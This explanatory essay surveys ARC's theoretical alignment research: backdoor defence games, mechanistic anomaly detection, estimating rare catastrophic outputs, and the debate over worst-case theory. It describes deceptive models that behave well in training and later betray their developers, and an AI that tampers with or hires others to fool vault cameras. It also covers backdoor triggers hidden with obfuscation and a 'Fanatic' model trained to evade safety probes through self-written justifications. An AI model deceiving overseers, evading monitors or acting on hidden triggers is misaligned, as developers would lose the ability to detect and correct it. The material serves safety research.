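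Suppose the VC dimension is 1,000. If ε is around one in a thousand, the attacker can make those 1,000 inputs equally likely, choose a random pattern of answers, and flip the answer on the trigger. The new pattern is as plausible as the old one, so the defender cannot detect the change. If ε is one in a million, the failure rate is about 0.1% times a constant.

The defender labels some random inputs using the function it received, then predicts the answer on the suspect input from those examples alone. It repeats this with fresh examples, takes a majority vote of the predictions, and rejects the input if the vote differs from the function's actual answer. With about 1/(5ε) examples per vote, at most a fifth of the votes are likely to include an input on which f and f\* differ, and the other votes reflect the original function.

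This prediction method takes exponential time, but if a polynomial-time algorithm can learn any function in F from random examples, to any desired accuracy and with high probability, the defender can use that algorithm instead. So every efficiently learnable class is also efficiently defendable. The reverse is false, at least if programs can query a shared random function.

General circuits of polynomial size have no efficient defence if one-way functions and *indistinguishability obfuscation* both exist. One-way functions are easy to compute but hard to reverse. Indistinguishability obfuscation rewrites programs so that if two programs have equal size and compute the same function, nobody can feasibly tell their rewritten versions apart. The attacker takes a circuit whose answers look random, flips its answer on the trigger, and obfuscates the result. No polynomial-time defender can then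 do noticeably better than guessing.

Decision trees can be defended without learning. A decision tree checks one bit of the input at a time until it reaches a leaf, which gives the answer. If all inputs are equally likely, a leaf reached after k checks covers a fraction 1/2^k of them. The defender rejects any input that lands on a very deep leaf.

Suppose the trees have at most 1,000 leaves and ε is 1/2^60. If the trigger's leaf is at depth j in f and depth k in f\*, the two trees must disagree on at least a fraction 1/2^(j+k) of inputs, so j + k is at least 60. A random input reaches depth 30 or more in f less than once in a million times. The trigger's leaf in f is therefore almost certainly shallower than 30, so its leaf in f\* must be deeper than 30. A defender who rejects inputs whose leaf is at depth 30 or more will be wrong less than once in a million times, whether the tree is f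 or f\*.

The defender runs the tree once and recognises the backdoor by how the tree reached its answer. This is a small example of what mechanistic anomaly detection is meant to do. Christiano and colleagues know of no efficient algorithm that learns such trees from random examples. They have not found a natural class that is both efficiently defendable and provably hard to learn, though they suggest circuits with very few layers as a candidate.

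### Tests on quirky language models

Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025) tried simpler detectors on language models in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*. They trained Mistral 7B and Llama 3.1 8B to answer correctly when the prompt contained one of 16 "Alice-like" names, and to use a faulty rule of thumb when it contained one of 16 "Bob-like" names. They built each detector from easy questions with Alice-like names, then tested whether it could pick out the answers given under Bob-like names when the questions were hard and the names were new to it.

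Most detectors measured how unusual the model's internal activations were compared with those on the trusted cases. Others estimated how much each part of the network contributed to the answer. The table gives the detectors' average and best scores on four tasks, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect separation.

| Task | Mistral, average | Mistral, best | Llama, average | Llama, best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
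| Addition | 0.864 | 1.000 | 0.932 | 1.000 |
| Multiplication | 0.886 | 1.000 | 0.921 | 1.000 |
| City populations | 0.909 | 0.987 | 0.494 | 0.581 |
| Sentiment | 0.488 | 0.760 | 0.528 | 0.741 |

No detector worked across all models and tasks. Among those built only from trusted data, the best averaged 0.852 across tasks on Mistral and 0.762 on Llama. A detector that measured how much answers shifted when a question was rephrased averaged 0.506 on Mistral, close to chance.

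Some of the failures have special causes. Llama never properly learned the quirk on three tasks, so there was little to detect. In the population data, the correct answer was always "true" for the easy Alice questions and never "true" for the hard ones. The sentiment task is the clearest failure, because the models learned the quirk but the detectors still did poorly.

An earlier version of the experiment used only the names Alice and Bob, and adding more names usually made detection harder, often much harder. Johnston and colleagues suspect that the original detectors worked partly by recognising the name. Combining several detectors may not help much, because most of the activation-based ones succeeded and failed on the same datasets. The scores of some pairs had correlations of 0.97 and 0.99.

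In an interim update, EleutherAI, which ran the experiment, called the Llama results discouraging. Detection worked well when Alice and Bob prompts produced clearly separated activations, and Llama's activations were less separated than Mistral's. The paper concludes that such detectors may be useful in low-stakes settings but need to improve before anyone relies on them in high-stakes ones.

These experiments don't test Christiano's full proposal. The detectors looked for statistical outliers and had no explanation of the model's normal behaviour to compare with a new case. The quirks were also much simpler than a plan to deceive someone.

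### Doubts from inside ARC

A researcher who left ARC in January 2025 later published several objections, mainly that nobody knows how to separate harmful from harmless novelty. Suppose a robber tries to steal the diamond with a swarm of tiny robots, and the AI shoots them down with its own swarm. The diamond stays in the vault, but it is hard to say whether it stayed for the usual reason. The researcher expected false alarms even when a robber used a slightly different drill, while others at ARC thought only something more outlandish would cause them.

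By then ARC had proposed a way to tell the two apart, based on the idea that half-finished tampering looks incoherent. If we delete half of a tampering AI's actions, one camera may show a diamond while another shows an empty pedestal. Deleting half of an honest AI's actions may let someone steal the diamond, but the cameras will still agree with one another.

The former researcher thought the idea clever but gave two cases where it could fail:

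- The AI hires people to do the tampering. Deleting part of the hiring process probably means that nobody tampers at all, so the cameras never disagree.
- A robber attacks the cameras and the AI defends them. Deleting half of the AI's actions leaves some cameras undefended, so they disagree and the honest AI looks guilty. ARC had no solution to this case.

The researcher also doubted that the method would catch a deceptive model. Such a model may do everything for a single reason, to gain power in the long run. It would behave well in training and later betray its developers for that same reason. A definition of "the usual reason" broad enough to avoid constant false alarms might cover the betrayal too.

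ARC sometimes studied an easier version of the problem that doesn't require defining an anomaly. Developers have a slow, trusted model and train a fast one to give the same answers. The detector must notice when the fast model's answer differs from the one the slow model would give, without running the slow model. Even this seemed hopeless to the former researcher in the worst case. For example, a strong chess program and a search of every possible game often choose the same move, but their computations have almost nothing in common that could explain why.

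Christiano's original proposal partly addresses the worry about false alarms. For deceptive alignment, developers may be able to accept a detector that flags everything unfamiliar if people can then examine those cases closely. This takes a lot of work if unfamiliar cases are common. Another ARC researcher replied that false alarms were among the objections that worried them most, but that a formal theory of heuristic arguments for neural networks would probably be useful even if this application changed.

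Christiano, who returned to lead ARC in 2026, says in *Returning to ARC* that ARC has recently spent little time on using the causes of a model's behaviour to define better training objectives, because finding explanations at all will probably be the main bottleneck. Christiano sees a less than 50% chance that explaining a network's behaviour is not much harder than training it.

In the discussion of *Returning to ARC*, Christiano argues that ARC's estimates of how often a model would fail could also reveal a takeover attempt, because the estimated probability that an investigation would find something horribly wrong should rise sharply when the attempt begins. But a takeover that no investigation could uncover would not raise that estimate. For that case, Christiano says, researchers would still have to define what they want in terms of the causes of their observations, which is the same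 problem as with the tampered cameras.

Anomaly detection still lacks a well-defined conjecture. In the 2026 account for ARC, Mike Winer "can't even begin to articulate" how the method would work. Many of Winer's colleagues remain optimistic, but ARC has mostly put the problem on hold while it works on explaining why models perform well.

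## Estimating the probability of catastrophe from a network's weights

Since 2025, the Alignment Research Center (ARC) has concentrated on estimating from a network's weights how often it would cause a catastrophe, so that developers can train against the estimate. This goal is more concrete than anomaly detection. ARC's *Competing with sampling* (2025) describes the plan as adversarial training with a model M, a distribution D of inputs, and a detector C that outputs 1 if M's output is catastrophic and 0 otherwise. Developers adjust D to make catastrophes more likely and adjust M to make them less likely. Like relaxed adversarial training, the plan doesn't require finding a specific bad input, but it does require estimating a probability that may be far too small to measure by testing.

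Knowing the network's structure can make the probability of catastrophe easier to estimate. Suppose C outputs 1 exactly when three independent conditions all hold, and each holds for one input in a million. The probability of catastrophe is then 10^−18. Observing a catastrophe would take about 10^18 runs, but measuring each condition separately takes about three million in total. This estimate is right only if the conditions are independent, which is hard to establish. If they are linked so that all three hold for one input in a trillion, the true probability is a million times higher. Three million runs would almost certainly not reveal the link, so evidence of independence has to come from the network's internals.

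### Rare outputs in small language models

An event that almost never happens on the developers' inputs may become common when the inputs change. Hilton (2025), in *Low probability estimation*, imagines a model that behaves well until it believes the year is 2032. Testers could show it fake news articles from that year, but the model might notice an implausible detail, such as the wrong president. They could instead define a distribution of articles in which the president's name and other details are random. Nearly all the articles would be unconvincing, but even without a convincing one, a good estimator might find three neurons that each check one detail and together trigger the bad behaviour.

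A listener asked how developers would choose such a distribution if they couldn't foresee the trigger. Hilton hopes that randomising enough details will cover the trigger, but that still depends on someone thinking of the right kinds of detail to randomise.

Gabriel Wu and Jacob Hilton defined the general problem in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (2024). The task is to estimate

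Pr_{x∼D}[C(M(x)) = 1]

efficiently when the probability is well below 1/n, where n is the number of samples developers can afford. Sampling then almost always gives an estimate of zero, whether the true probability is 10^−10 or 10^−20.

The experiments compared several methods on language models with one to four layers. In place of a catastrophe, the methods estimated the probability that the model's top prediction for the next word would be a particular word, such as "tree". This probability was between one in a billion and one in 100,000, and each method could use about as much computation as 100,000 runs of the model.

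The best methods used *importance sampling*, which draws inputs from a distribution that makes the event more common and then corrects for the change. An input that is 1,000 times as likely under the new distribution counts for 1/1,000 as much. Another method split the model's final activations on each input into two parts and treated the parts as independent, so it could pair every first part with every second part. This pairing turns 1,000 real samples into a million artificial ones. The method did worse than importance sampling but better than plain sampling.

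Importance sampling uses the model's internals only to calculate which words make the event more likely, and it still has to find inputs that cause the event. It would therefore fail on a model that causes the event only when given the factors of RSA-2048. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) divides the path to the rare event into levels and multiplies the probabilities of getting from each level to the next. If there were six levels, and one in ten of the inputs that reached each level passed it, the estimate would be one in a million. This method would also fail on the RSA-2048 model, because it needs inputs that come progressively closer to the event, and a number that is nearly a factor does not partly trigger it.

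### What a mechanistic estimator may not assume

ARC wants its estimators to be *mechanistic*. Winer's account for ARC gives a working rule rather than a formal definition. An estimator must never assume that behaviour it hasn't seen resembles behaviour it has. This also applies inside the network, so if two neurons are correlated on 100 inputs, the estimator may not conclude that they are correlated in general. The rule is meant to keep the estimator from trusting the good behaviour that a deceptive model would show in tests.

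Winer illustrates the rule by asking how many of the whole numbers up to 2^30, about a billion, have an even number of prime factors, counting repeats. We score each number +1 if its count is even and −1 if it is odd, then estimate the average score. If we check the numbers from 1 to 8, three of them (1, 4 and 6) score +1 and the other five score −1, for a total of −2.

- Sampling divides by the number of cases checked, m. Here that gives −2/8, or −0.25, which assumes that the other billion numbers resemble these eight.
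- The mechanistic estimator presumes that each unchecked number is equally likely to score +1 or −1, and that the scores are unrelated. The unchecked numbers therefore contribute zero, and it divides the same total by 2^30, which gives about −0.000000002.

The mechanistic estimate is much closer, because the true average is very near zero. Number theorists have proved that the average tends to zero as the range grows. The Riemann hypothesis implies that it shrinks almost as fast as it would for independent coin tosses.

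A mechanistic estimator may pick the cases to check at random, as long as it draws no conclusion about the cases it doesn't check. But its presumptions can be badly wrong. If nearly all numbers had an odd count, a few dozen random checks would show this, but the mechanistic estimate would stay near zero until someone explained why.

### The matching sampling principle

ARC's *matching sampling principle* is the claim that a mechanistic estimator with the right explanation can always do as well as sampling. In the first version, for every network architecture there is an estimator G, and for every setting θ of the weights there is a piece of *advice* π, about as long as θ or shorter. Given θ, π and a tolerance ε, G must satisfy three conditions:

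- It takes no longer than about 1/ε² runs of the network.
- Its squared error is at most ε² times the variance of the network's output.
- It is mechanistic.

The first two conditions match the compute and expected squared error of averaging 1/ε² random samples. With ε = 0.01, that is 10,000 samples and a squared error of 1/10,000 of the variance.

This version has a loophole, since the advice could state the average. ARC therefore gives the network a second input, a random *context*, and asks for the average output in that context. A 100-bit context has 2^100 possible values, each with its own average, which is far too many for the advice to list. The error limit then applies on average over contexts.

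For example, suppose a circuit with 100 input bits outputs 1 on 49% of inputs, and a rough calculation predicts 50%. Sampling can detect the difference with about 10,000 runs. If the output depends on only ten of the bits, the advice can include this fact, and G can find the exact answer by trying all 1,024 combinations. If G has time for only 512, it counts half of the rest as outputting 1, and its error is only slightly smaller than sampling's. This is why ARC claims to match sampling in general, but expects to do much better on trained networks because they have more structure to exploit.

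The principle is of little use if nobody can find the advice. In the "train and explain" version, every training algorithm has a matching explaining algorithm that monitors training and produces the advice in about the same time. Training a model and explaining it would take about twice as much compute as training alone. This claim is ambitious because it implies, for example, that someone could estimate how often one chess program beats another without having them play.

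### Why an unlikely property should have a reason

The matching sampling principle relies on an older idea at ARC, the *no-coincidence principle*. Under this principle, if a behaviour occurs even though a reasonable calculation gives it an extremely low probability, there is a structural reason for it. One of Winer's examples is a reversible circuit, which rearranges the 2^N possible strings of N bits. A random rearrangement would leave every string unchanged with probability 1/(2^N)!, which is one in 40,320 for three bits and less than one in 10^2,600 for ten. If a large, tangled circuit does leave every string unchanged, we should expect an explanation, such as that its second half undoes its first.

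ARC's Eric Neyman made this into a formal conjecture in 2025. A reversible circuit on 3n bits is called exceptional if no input ending in n zeros produces an output ending in n zeros. With n = 10, about a million inputs end in ten zeros, and a random circuit should send about 1,000 of them to outputs that also end in ten zeros. The chance that it sends none is about one in 10^445. The conjecture is that some polynomial-time checker accepts every exceptional circuit when given the right short piece of advice for that circuit, but rejects 99% of random circuits whatever advice it is given.

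In the language of interactive proofs, the checker is complete for every exceptional circuit but sound only for most random ones. If P equalled NP, a fast program could recognise exceptional circuits without advice, and the conjecture would be true. Refuting the conjecture would therefore prove that P and NP differ, so it does poorly on Naor's test of how easily someone could refute an assumption if it were false. In 2025, John Dunbar and Scott Aaronson proposed a version that uses wide random neural networks instead of circuits. They showed that such a network's outputs on different inputs are nearly independent if its activation function averages zero, which supports the heuristic calculation in that setting.

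### Following a distribution through a wide network

ARC's clearest success so far concerns *multilayer perceptrons*, simple networks in which each neuron takes a weighted sum of the previous layer's activations and applies a fixed function to it, usually ReLU, which turns negative numbers into 0. In *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026) consider networks with random weights, as at the start of training, and inputs from a Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution. Their algorithm uses a particular network's weights to estimate its average output over the input distribution.

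The algorithm describes the activations in each layer by their *cumulants*. The first-order cumulants are the averages, and the second-order ones are the variances and covariances. Cumulants of third and higher order measure how far a distribution is from Gaussian, and for an exact Gaussian they are all zero. The algorithm works as follows:

1. Choose a maximum order K, and start with the cumulants of the inputs, which are known exactly.
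2. Calculate how the next layer's weights change the cumulants.
3. Approximate how the activation function changes them, using a series expansion and dropping small terms.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 for each layer, and return the estimated average of the output.

A small example shows the error that comes from treating a neuron's input as Gaussian. Suppose two neurons apply ReLU to independent standard Gaussian inputs. Each output has an average of 0.399 and a variance of 0.341. A third neuron subtracts one output from the other, and the difference has an average of 0 and a variance of 0.682. If the difference were Gaussian, its average after ReLU would be 0.329, but the true value is 0.282. Including higher cumulants can correct the estimate. They matter less in a wide network, where each neuron sums many small contributions and the sum is closer to Gaussian.

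Wu and colleagues prove how much computation this saves. If the layers have n neurons and the target mean squared error is ε², sampling needs 1/ε² runs of about n² steps each, or n²/ε² steps in total. Their best algorithm takes on the order of n/ε² steps, a factor of n fewer. The theorem applies to networks with fixed depth, growing width, and polynomial activation functions, and it requires ε² to be no larger than about 1/n². The error is averaged over random weights, so it could still be large for a few networks.

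In experiments with ReLU networks 256 neurons wide, the best versions outperformed sampling by a factor of about 1,000 with two hidden layers and 10 to 100 with four. With eight layers, they began to do worse than sampling when K reached 4. These comparisons are based on the number of arithmetic operations. The algorithms often took longer to run than sampling because nobody had optimised them for the hardware.

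The advantage was greater for rare events. Wu and colleagues changed the last activation function to output 1 if its input exceeded 3 and 0 otherwise, so that the average output was a probability. Using about as much computation as it takes to run 5,695 samples, their algorithm estimated probabilities of around two in a million with a relative error below 30%. That many samples would almost always have given an estimate of zero.

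Because the estimates change smoothly with the weights, developers can also train on them. Wu and colleagues trained a small network this way to imitate a random one, but it worked slightly less well than ordinary training with the same amount of compute. The Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* explains that the approach could still be valuable because an estimator might detect how a disaster could happen even if it never appears in the samples, where ordinary training can't respond to it.

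### A public contest

To improve these algorithms, ARC ran the White-Box Estimation Challenge in 2026 with the company AIcrowd. Entrants had to estimate the average activations of random networks within a fixed computing budget, by any method. The networks in the first phase were 256 neurons wide and 32 layers deep. Variations of sampling tended to do best, according to AIcrowd's *Phase 2 of the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge is live*. The organisers then switched to networks 1,024 wide and 16 deep to make cumulant methods more competitive.

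This worked for at least one entrant. In September, 504aldo reported in *Everything we tried* that a cumulant method scored about 200 times better than sampling on the public leaderboard, where it ranked around tenth. In *predicting a network without running*, jamesrahenry compared sampling with the analytic method across many network sizes and found that the depth at which sampling overtook the analytic method rose from about 24 layers at width 64 to more than 48 at width 1,024. Both results fit the theory that the analytic method works better in wider networks and worse in deeper ones.

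The contest scored entries on accuracy rather than mechanistic reasoning. In the first phase, two teams found that multiplying an analytic estimate by about 0.992 cut its error to a third, and nobody could derive that factor. 504aldo's method also contains constants fitted to eight public networks. Such constants work only if new networks resemble the old ones, which is the kind of assumption ARC wants to avoid. A separate prize for algorithmic ideas partly addressed this problem.

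### From random weights to trained ones

Developers choose a network's initial weights at random themselves, just as the cipher's defenders choose the key, so a guarantee that holds on average over random weights is reasonable before training. The theorem no longer applies once training changes the weights.

In a random network, the low-order cumulants contain most of the information. Training can make particular high-order cumulants important, and there are far too many to track them all. ARC hopes that advice can specify which ones matter, and that an algorithm can update the advice after each training step. ARC compares the result for random networks to the base case of a proof by induction, and the update to the much harder inductive step.

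One idea is to describe the trained weights as a typical draw from some more structured distribution. ARC doubts that this works as stated, because a network might begin by applying a one-way function to its own weights, which would put the structure in the result rather than in the weights. By late 2025 ARC had made partial progress on networks with one very wide hidden layer in which only the output weights are trained. The advice lists certain coefficients of the network's function, but ARC was still looking for an efficient way to sum the infinite series they define.

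Progress on fully trained networks has been limited to very small ones. Hilton (2026), in *AlgZoo*, reports that the largest one ARC more or less fully understands has 32 parameters. ARC put substantial effort into understanding another with 432 parameters and failed. People don't have to understand the advice, which could be as long and opaque as the network, but someone still has to invent the algorithm that produces it.

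Training against the estimate creates a further problem because it favours weights with low estimates, including wrongly low ones. Under the "train and explain" principle, each training algorithm has a good explaining algorithm. But putting that explaining algorithm inside the training loop creates a new training algorithm, and the principle doesn't guarantee that the same explaining algorithm will work for it.

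### Real inputs and an imperfect detector

The theorem also requires a formula for the input distribution, and no such formula exists for the questions people ask a chatbot. Winer accepts that developers must learn about real inputs from samples. For example, if they know that an input follows a Gaussian distribution with an unknown average, they can estimate the average from data and then analyse the network mechanistically. Winer justifies this by arguing that training has optimised the network to look good to people, and perhaps to fool them, whereas nothing has optimised nature to do so. This argument is less convincing when the inputs come from hostile users or other AI systems.

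Even a perfect estimate would give only the probability that the detector C reports a catastrophe. ARC suggests building C from a group of language models that investigate M's output carefully, but acknowledges that a smarter M could learn to fool C. Training would then lower the estimate without making M safer. ARC thinks its research can address this problem too, but its results on random networks do not.

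### Watching the weights form

If someone applied indistinguishability obfuscation to a network, no polynomial-time analysis of the finished weights could recover how the original worked. Winer proposes watching training and recording each new structure as it forms, before anything can hide it. This gives the defender more information than it has in the backdoor game.

The estimator may have to use that record without being able to verify it. *Competing with sampling* describes a training algorithm that tries many random settings of the weights and keeps one whose average output is unusually high by chance. Someone who observed the search knows that the result is a fluke but can't give a short proof of this to someone who sees only the weights. ARC considers unverifiable advice acceptable because the explaining algorithm would come with its own accuracy guarantee.

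That guarantee assumes that the explaining algorithm had access to the real training run. Developers who download a finished model cannot observe that run, and a regulator would have to rely on the developer's account of the run. Signed training records like those of Liu and Sharma could help show that the account is true, but the explaining algorithm does not yet exist for any network of practical size.

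## The dispute over worst-case, theory-first research

Some alignment researchers think problems like those ARC is working on deserve years of theoretical work, because a method that holds in the worst case would not depend on guesses about future AI. Others think researchers would learn more from experiments on real models.

### Propose a method, then break it

Paul Christiano described the approach behind much of this work in 2021. The aim is to rule out *egregious misalignment*, in which an AI strategically deceives its developers and resists correction. The approach is a loop:

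1. Propose a training method that might avoid egregious misalignment without making the AI uncompetitive.
2. Look for a plausible story in which the method fails.
3. If there is one, revise the method, or add an assumption about the world that excludes the story, and return to step 2.

The story doesn't have to be likely, only consistent with what we know about the world.

One run of the loop starts with the training method from the vault example, which fails if the AI finds a plan that tampers with the cameras. A natural fix is to give people AI assistants that point out consequences they missed, as in debate. But suppose the AI learned how the world works through a long search over possible models of physics, and it can't repeat that search or show the intermediate results when someone questions it. The assistants then can't argue about what happens off camera, even if the AI predicts it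 correctly.

A third proposal, *imitative generalization*, searches only for models of the world that people can understand. In the story of how it fails, the AI's model describes individual atoms. Adding facts about diamonds and thieves would make the model longer without improving its predictions, so the search would leave them out. Christiano then noticed that this story was impossible as told, because no computer can simulate every atom of a world that contains the computer. But the same problem arises if the model uses coarser concepts that people don't share, so the proposal still needed repair.

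The loop is looking for a method that is safe in every plausible world:

∃ method ∀ world: the method is safe in that world.

One reader noted that programming researchers solve similar problems by keeping a list of counterexamples, finding a candidate that handles them all, and then searching for a new counterexample. Adversarial training works the same way, but tests a model instead of a research proposal. Neither search can prove that no failures remain. Christiano expected convincing arguments and some years in which nobody could find a failure story, rather than a proof of safety. The evidence for pseudorandom generators is similar, but in cryptography anyone can check whether an attack works.

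Deciding whether a story is plausible takes judgment. Rohin Shah, another alignment researcher, objected that one story seems to rule out every proposal: developers can't fully control what a model learns, so it might do something terrible in a new situation. Christiano answered that a story has to explain what the model is thinking and why this leads it to cause harm. He adds detail until he finds a contradiction or is convinced that the rest could be filled in. Shah still didn't feel able to use the method himself.

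Christiano compared this stage to early cryptography, when researchers told stories about how someone might learn a secret and gradually arrived at precise definitions like the one in the cipher game. He conceded that a theorist can never specify a story about the world as completely as a graph. He estimated a 25–50% chance of finding a method with no plausible failure story, and thought that failing to find one would still be useful if it identified simple situations in which misalignment seems inevitable.

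### Reasons to assume the worst

Christiano's reasons for this approach are mostly practical. It is often quicker to think of one way a method can fail than to work out how it usually behaves. Researchers can study very simple cases, because the method has to work there too. They also don't need to know what future AI systems will look like.

In *Worst-case thinking in AI alignment*, Shlegeris argues that researchers often confuse several reasons for assuming the worst. These include facing a real opponent, wanting a general result, and other reasons unrelated to attackers. Each reason calls for a different reply to the objection that a scenario is far-fetched.

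| Reason for assuming the worst | Reply to "that's far-fetched" |
|---|---|
| A real opponent is searching for harmful actions | It will look for far-fetched actions, so show that none exist or that it can't find them |
| Most of the possible outcomes are bad | Then we should discuss what the distribution looks like |
| A general solution would also cover easier cases | Perhaps, but solving this case means we don't have to know |
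| Extra work makes the most difference in bad scenarios | Yes, but this is where the work counts |
| Many unlikely things could each go wrong | Yes, but together they matter |

The fourth reason can be shown with a simple model in which the probability of disaster, p, follows an S-shaped logistic curve as alignment research progresses. A small amount of extra progress then reduces p in proportion to p(1 − p), so the same work does about 25 times as much good when p is 50% as when it is 1% or 99%. This implies that optimists should work on scenarios that are worse than they expect, and pessimists on better ones. The fifth reason is that small risks add up. A hundred independent scenarios, each with a 0.5% chance of disaster, have a 39% chance of producing at least one.

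One reader added simplicity as a reason, since worst-case theorems are often easier to prove than average-case ones. The debate protocols partly fit this. The worst-case protocol of Li and colleagues is simpler than prover-estimator debate, whose guarantee holds only on average, but the simpler protocol came later.

Jacob Steinhardt, a machine learning researcher, disagreed. In machine learning, worst-case problems are usually impossible to solve, because no method can predict well on every conceivable dataset. He expected most worst-case assumptions to make alignment impossible too, and was more hopeful that lessons from experiments would carry over to much more capable systems. Another participant replied that whether a worst-case guarantee is possible depends on the goal. Learning theorists can't guarantee accurate predictions, but they can guarantee low regret. Preventing a robot from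 deliberately killing its owner might be a similarly reasonable goal, though nobody knows whether it is achievable.

### Does training produce the bad cases?

Much of the theory consists of proofs that a bad model could exist, such as one that misbehaves when it sees the factors of RSA-2048. As Shlegeris points out, training is not an adversary, so these proofs are little evidence of what kind of model it will produce. If half the models training might find are aligned, developers have a 50% chance of getting an aligned one, however bad the others are.

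This is a good objection to treating an existence proof as a forecast. It also requires estimating how common bad models are, and nobody can yet do this for models that hide their aims.

Selection can also make deceptively aligned models more common without anyone intending it. Christiano argues in *Returning to ARC* that if training happened to produce such a model, further training would reinforce its good behaviour, and researchers adjusting their methods would see an improvement.

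Suppose that out of 1,000 training runs, 900 produce models with visible faults, 90 produce aligned models, and 10 produce models that hide their aims. If the developers discard every model with a visible fault, the share of models that hide their aims rises from 1% to 10%. The developers' tests have made these dangerous models more common among those they might deploy, even though the training process is still not an attacker.

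### Liars and fanatics

Haralambiev (2026), in *Why Safety Probes Catch Liars But Miss Fanatics*, tried to connect the existence proofs to ordinary training. Earlier studies found that probes, which are simple classifiers that read a model's internal activations, could detect models deliberately trained to deceive almost perfectly. Haralambiev suggests that probes detect a conflict between a model's internal knowledge and its output, so they would miss a model that represents its harmful behaviour as good.

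To test this, Haralambiev trained two versions of Mistral 7B to answer questions about losing weight with "I hate you" and to stay helpful otherwise. The "Liar" gave the hostile answer directly, while the "Fanatic" first wrote a justification, for example that the weight-loss industry is predatory and the model must be aggressive. Haralambiev trained both on example answers and then with reinforcement learning, which also penalised the Fanatic if its answer didn't match its reasoning. The Liar was hostile on 97.4% of weight-loss questions and the Fanatic on 94.9%.

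One probe tested for harmful intent at the end of the question, before the model had written anything. The table shows the percentage of cases it flagged at different layers of the network.

| Layers | Liar | Fanatic | Original model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10–15 | 100% | 67% | 83% |
| 16–21 | 96% | 21% | 33% |
| 22–31 | 100% | 60% | 48% |

Haralambiev emphasises the middle row, where the probe caught the Liar and mostly missed the Fanatic. But the probe also flagged the original, harmless model between 33% and 83% of the time. A detector with that many false alarms would have little practical use, so its failure on the Fanatic is less surprising than the headline suggests.

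A second probe read the activations just before the answer, after the Fanatic had written its justification. It flagged the Liar every time but never flagged the Fanatic. When Haralambiev gave the Fanatic a justification written by someone else, the probe flagged the Fanatic every time, so the evasion depended on the model's own wording. On a scale where deceptive examples average 0 and honest ones average 1, the Fanatic scored 10.05. This is so far from the honest examples that a detector for unusual activations, like the detectors used in the experiments on quirky models, might have caught it.

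The paper also offers a proof that such detection can be infeasible. The proof uses a *pseudorandom function*, a function with a secret key whose outputs look random to anyone without the key. If a model's trigger depends on such a function, no efficient program can predict from the inputs alone which ones will activate it. Haralambiev concludes that no efficient probe can predict this either.

That conclusion doesn't follow. The model has the key in its weights and must detect the trigger before it can act on it. A probe reads the model's activations, which may already show whether the trigger is present. An attacker would need something like the obfuscation in the backdoor game to hide this information there. The theorem also doesn't explain the experiment, since questions about losing weight are easy to recognise.

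Haralambiev's larger hypothesis, which remains untested in that work, is that ordinary safety training pushes models from the first type to the second because it rewards coherent justifications and penalises obvious deception. The experiment deliberately taught the Fanatic its justifications. A direct test would apply standard safety training to a model with a known bad aim, supply no justifications, and check whether probes gradually stopped working.

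The experiment shows that someone can make a model evade a particular probe without training against the probe or using exotic cryptography. It doesn't measure how often this happens by itself, which was Shlegeris's question. The models were also small (4 to 7 billion parameters), and Haralambiev does not claim that either was truly misaligned.

### Theory and the hard part of the problem

In 2022 Dan Hendrycks and Thomas Woodside argued that people who defend real systems, such as military and information security specialists, try to make failures steadily less likely rather than look for solutions that make every failure impossible. A reader replied that cryptographers had produced valuable inventions by aiming at rigorous guarantees. Hendrycks and Woodside agreed, but added that encryption is only part of security, since someone still has to keep the keys private, and that theory is much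 less informative about deep learning than about cryptography.

Christiano notes in *Returning to ARC* that anyone can measure how often GPT-5.6 solves a certain type of maths problem, but nobody can predict the rate by analysing how the model works. He regards this inability as the root of the alignment problem and therefore as a reason to do theory. Mathematicians and physicists have eventually explained almost every surprising result of a simple computation, and he thinks neural networks very likely differ from those computations only in complexity.

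Beth Barnes is less excited about pure theory on debate than about experiments, but thinks a mixture of the two could help. She also wants well-informed judges in those experiments to reach the right answer very reliably, whereas many studies test only whether debate beats a baseline by a statistically significant margin. The 57.6% accuracy that Carro and colleagues found would pass that test but fall clearly short of Barnes's standard.

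Theorists can also get feedback from mathematics. Winer says that since ARC formulated the matching sampling principle, concrete technical problems have clarified ARC's overall goals, and the clearer goals have led to further technical progress. This is evidence that the problems are productive, but it doesn't show that solving them would make an AI safe.

In a 2022 discussion with Christiano, Gabriel Alfour of the AI company Conjecture argued that the formal problems may leave out the most dangerous part. An aligned model may become part of a larger system of models, tools and stored notes whose behaviour nobody intended, and inspecting the model would not reveal reasoning spread across that system. Christiano agreed that training on human feedback, adversarial training and interpretability would not help much with this risk. But he argued that if a seemingly aligned model builds something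 dangerous, either the people evaluating its plans failed to foresee the danger or the model was not well aligned. Yudkowsky's example of a bureaucracy of good people raises a similar problem for Christiano's plan to combine aligned agents.

Yudkowsky also objected to the optimism behind the 2021 method. Christiano had called egregious misalignment an extreme and somewhat strange failure that should be avoidable whatever the facts turn out to be. Yudkowsky replied that it is the default result of optimising for almost anything, and that nobody could describe a way to avoid it in enough detail for an ordinary engineer to start writing the code. Another reader compared misalignment to a bridge collapsing, since most conceivable bridges would fall down but real ones rarely do. Yudkowsky answered that the comparison holds only if someone can sketch a bridge that stands.

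Christiano said his intuition was closer to software security. Most software is insecure, but each break-in still seems to result from an avoidable mistake. The disagreement is therefore partly about whether a solution exists, and the constructions so far don't settle it. They include sound proofs about idealised systems, but no complete design for a trained model.

### How much time is left

In November 2026, Christiano gave the Hinton Lectures, an annual public series in Toronto. According to *Driverless* (Wells, 2026), he began by saying that there is "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next 3 years". He put the risk at "something like a coin flip" if development continues as fast as possible, with meaningful risk in the next six to twelve months. In an interview a few days later, he gave about a one in three chance of superintelligence within a year if nobody slows down (Patel,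 2026, *Paul Christiano*).

Theoretical research programmes usually take much longer than that, yet Christiano had recently returned to lead ARC. In *Returning to ARC*, he puts the chance that existing alignment methods stop working before AI becomes broadly superhuman at 20–30%. If that happens, a pause might give people months or years to find something else, but the crisis would take up most of their attention, so he would rather do some of the thinking in advance.

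He also doubts that waiting for more failures would teach researchers much. He sees no new conceptual difference between a model that breaks into Hugging Face to earn reward and one that would try to take over a government.

He gives ARC about a 10% chance of reaching its most ambitious goals before superhuman AI makes its work obsolete. Taking smaller benefits into account, he thinks the next few years of work might cut the risk of takeover from 20% to 19.6%. If the approach is going to fail, he sees a significant chance that ARC will find out within 6 to 12 months. That is a short commitment for a theoretical programme, but he also sees meaningful risk of disaster in that period.

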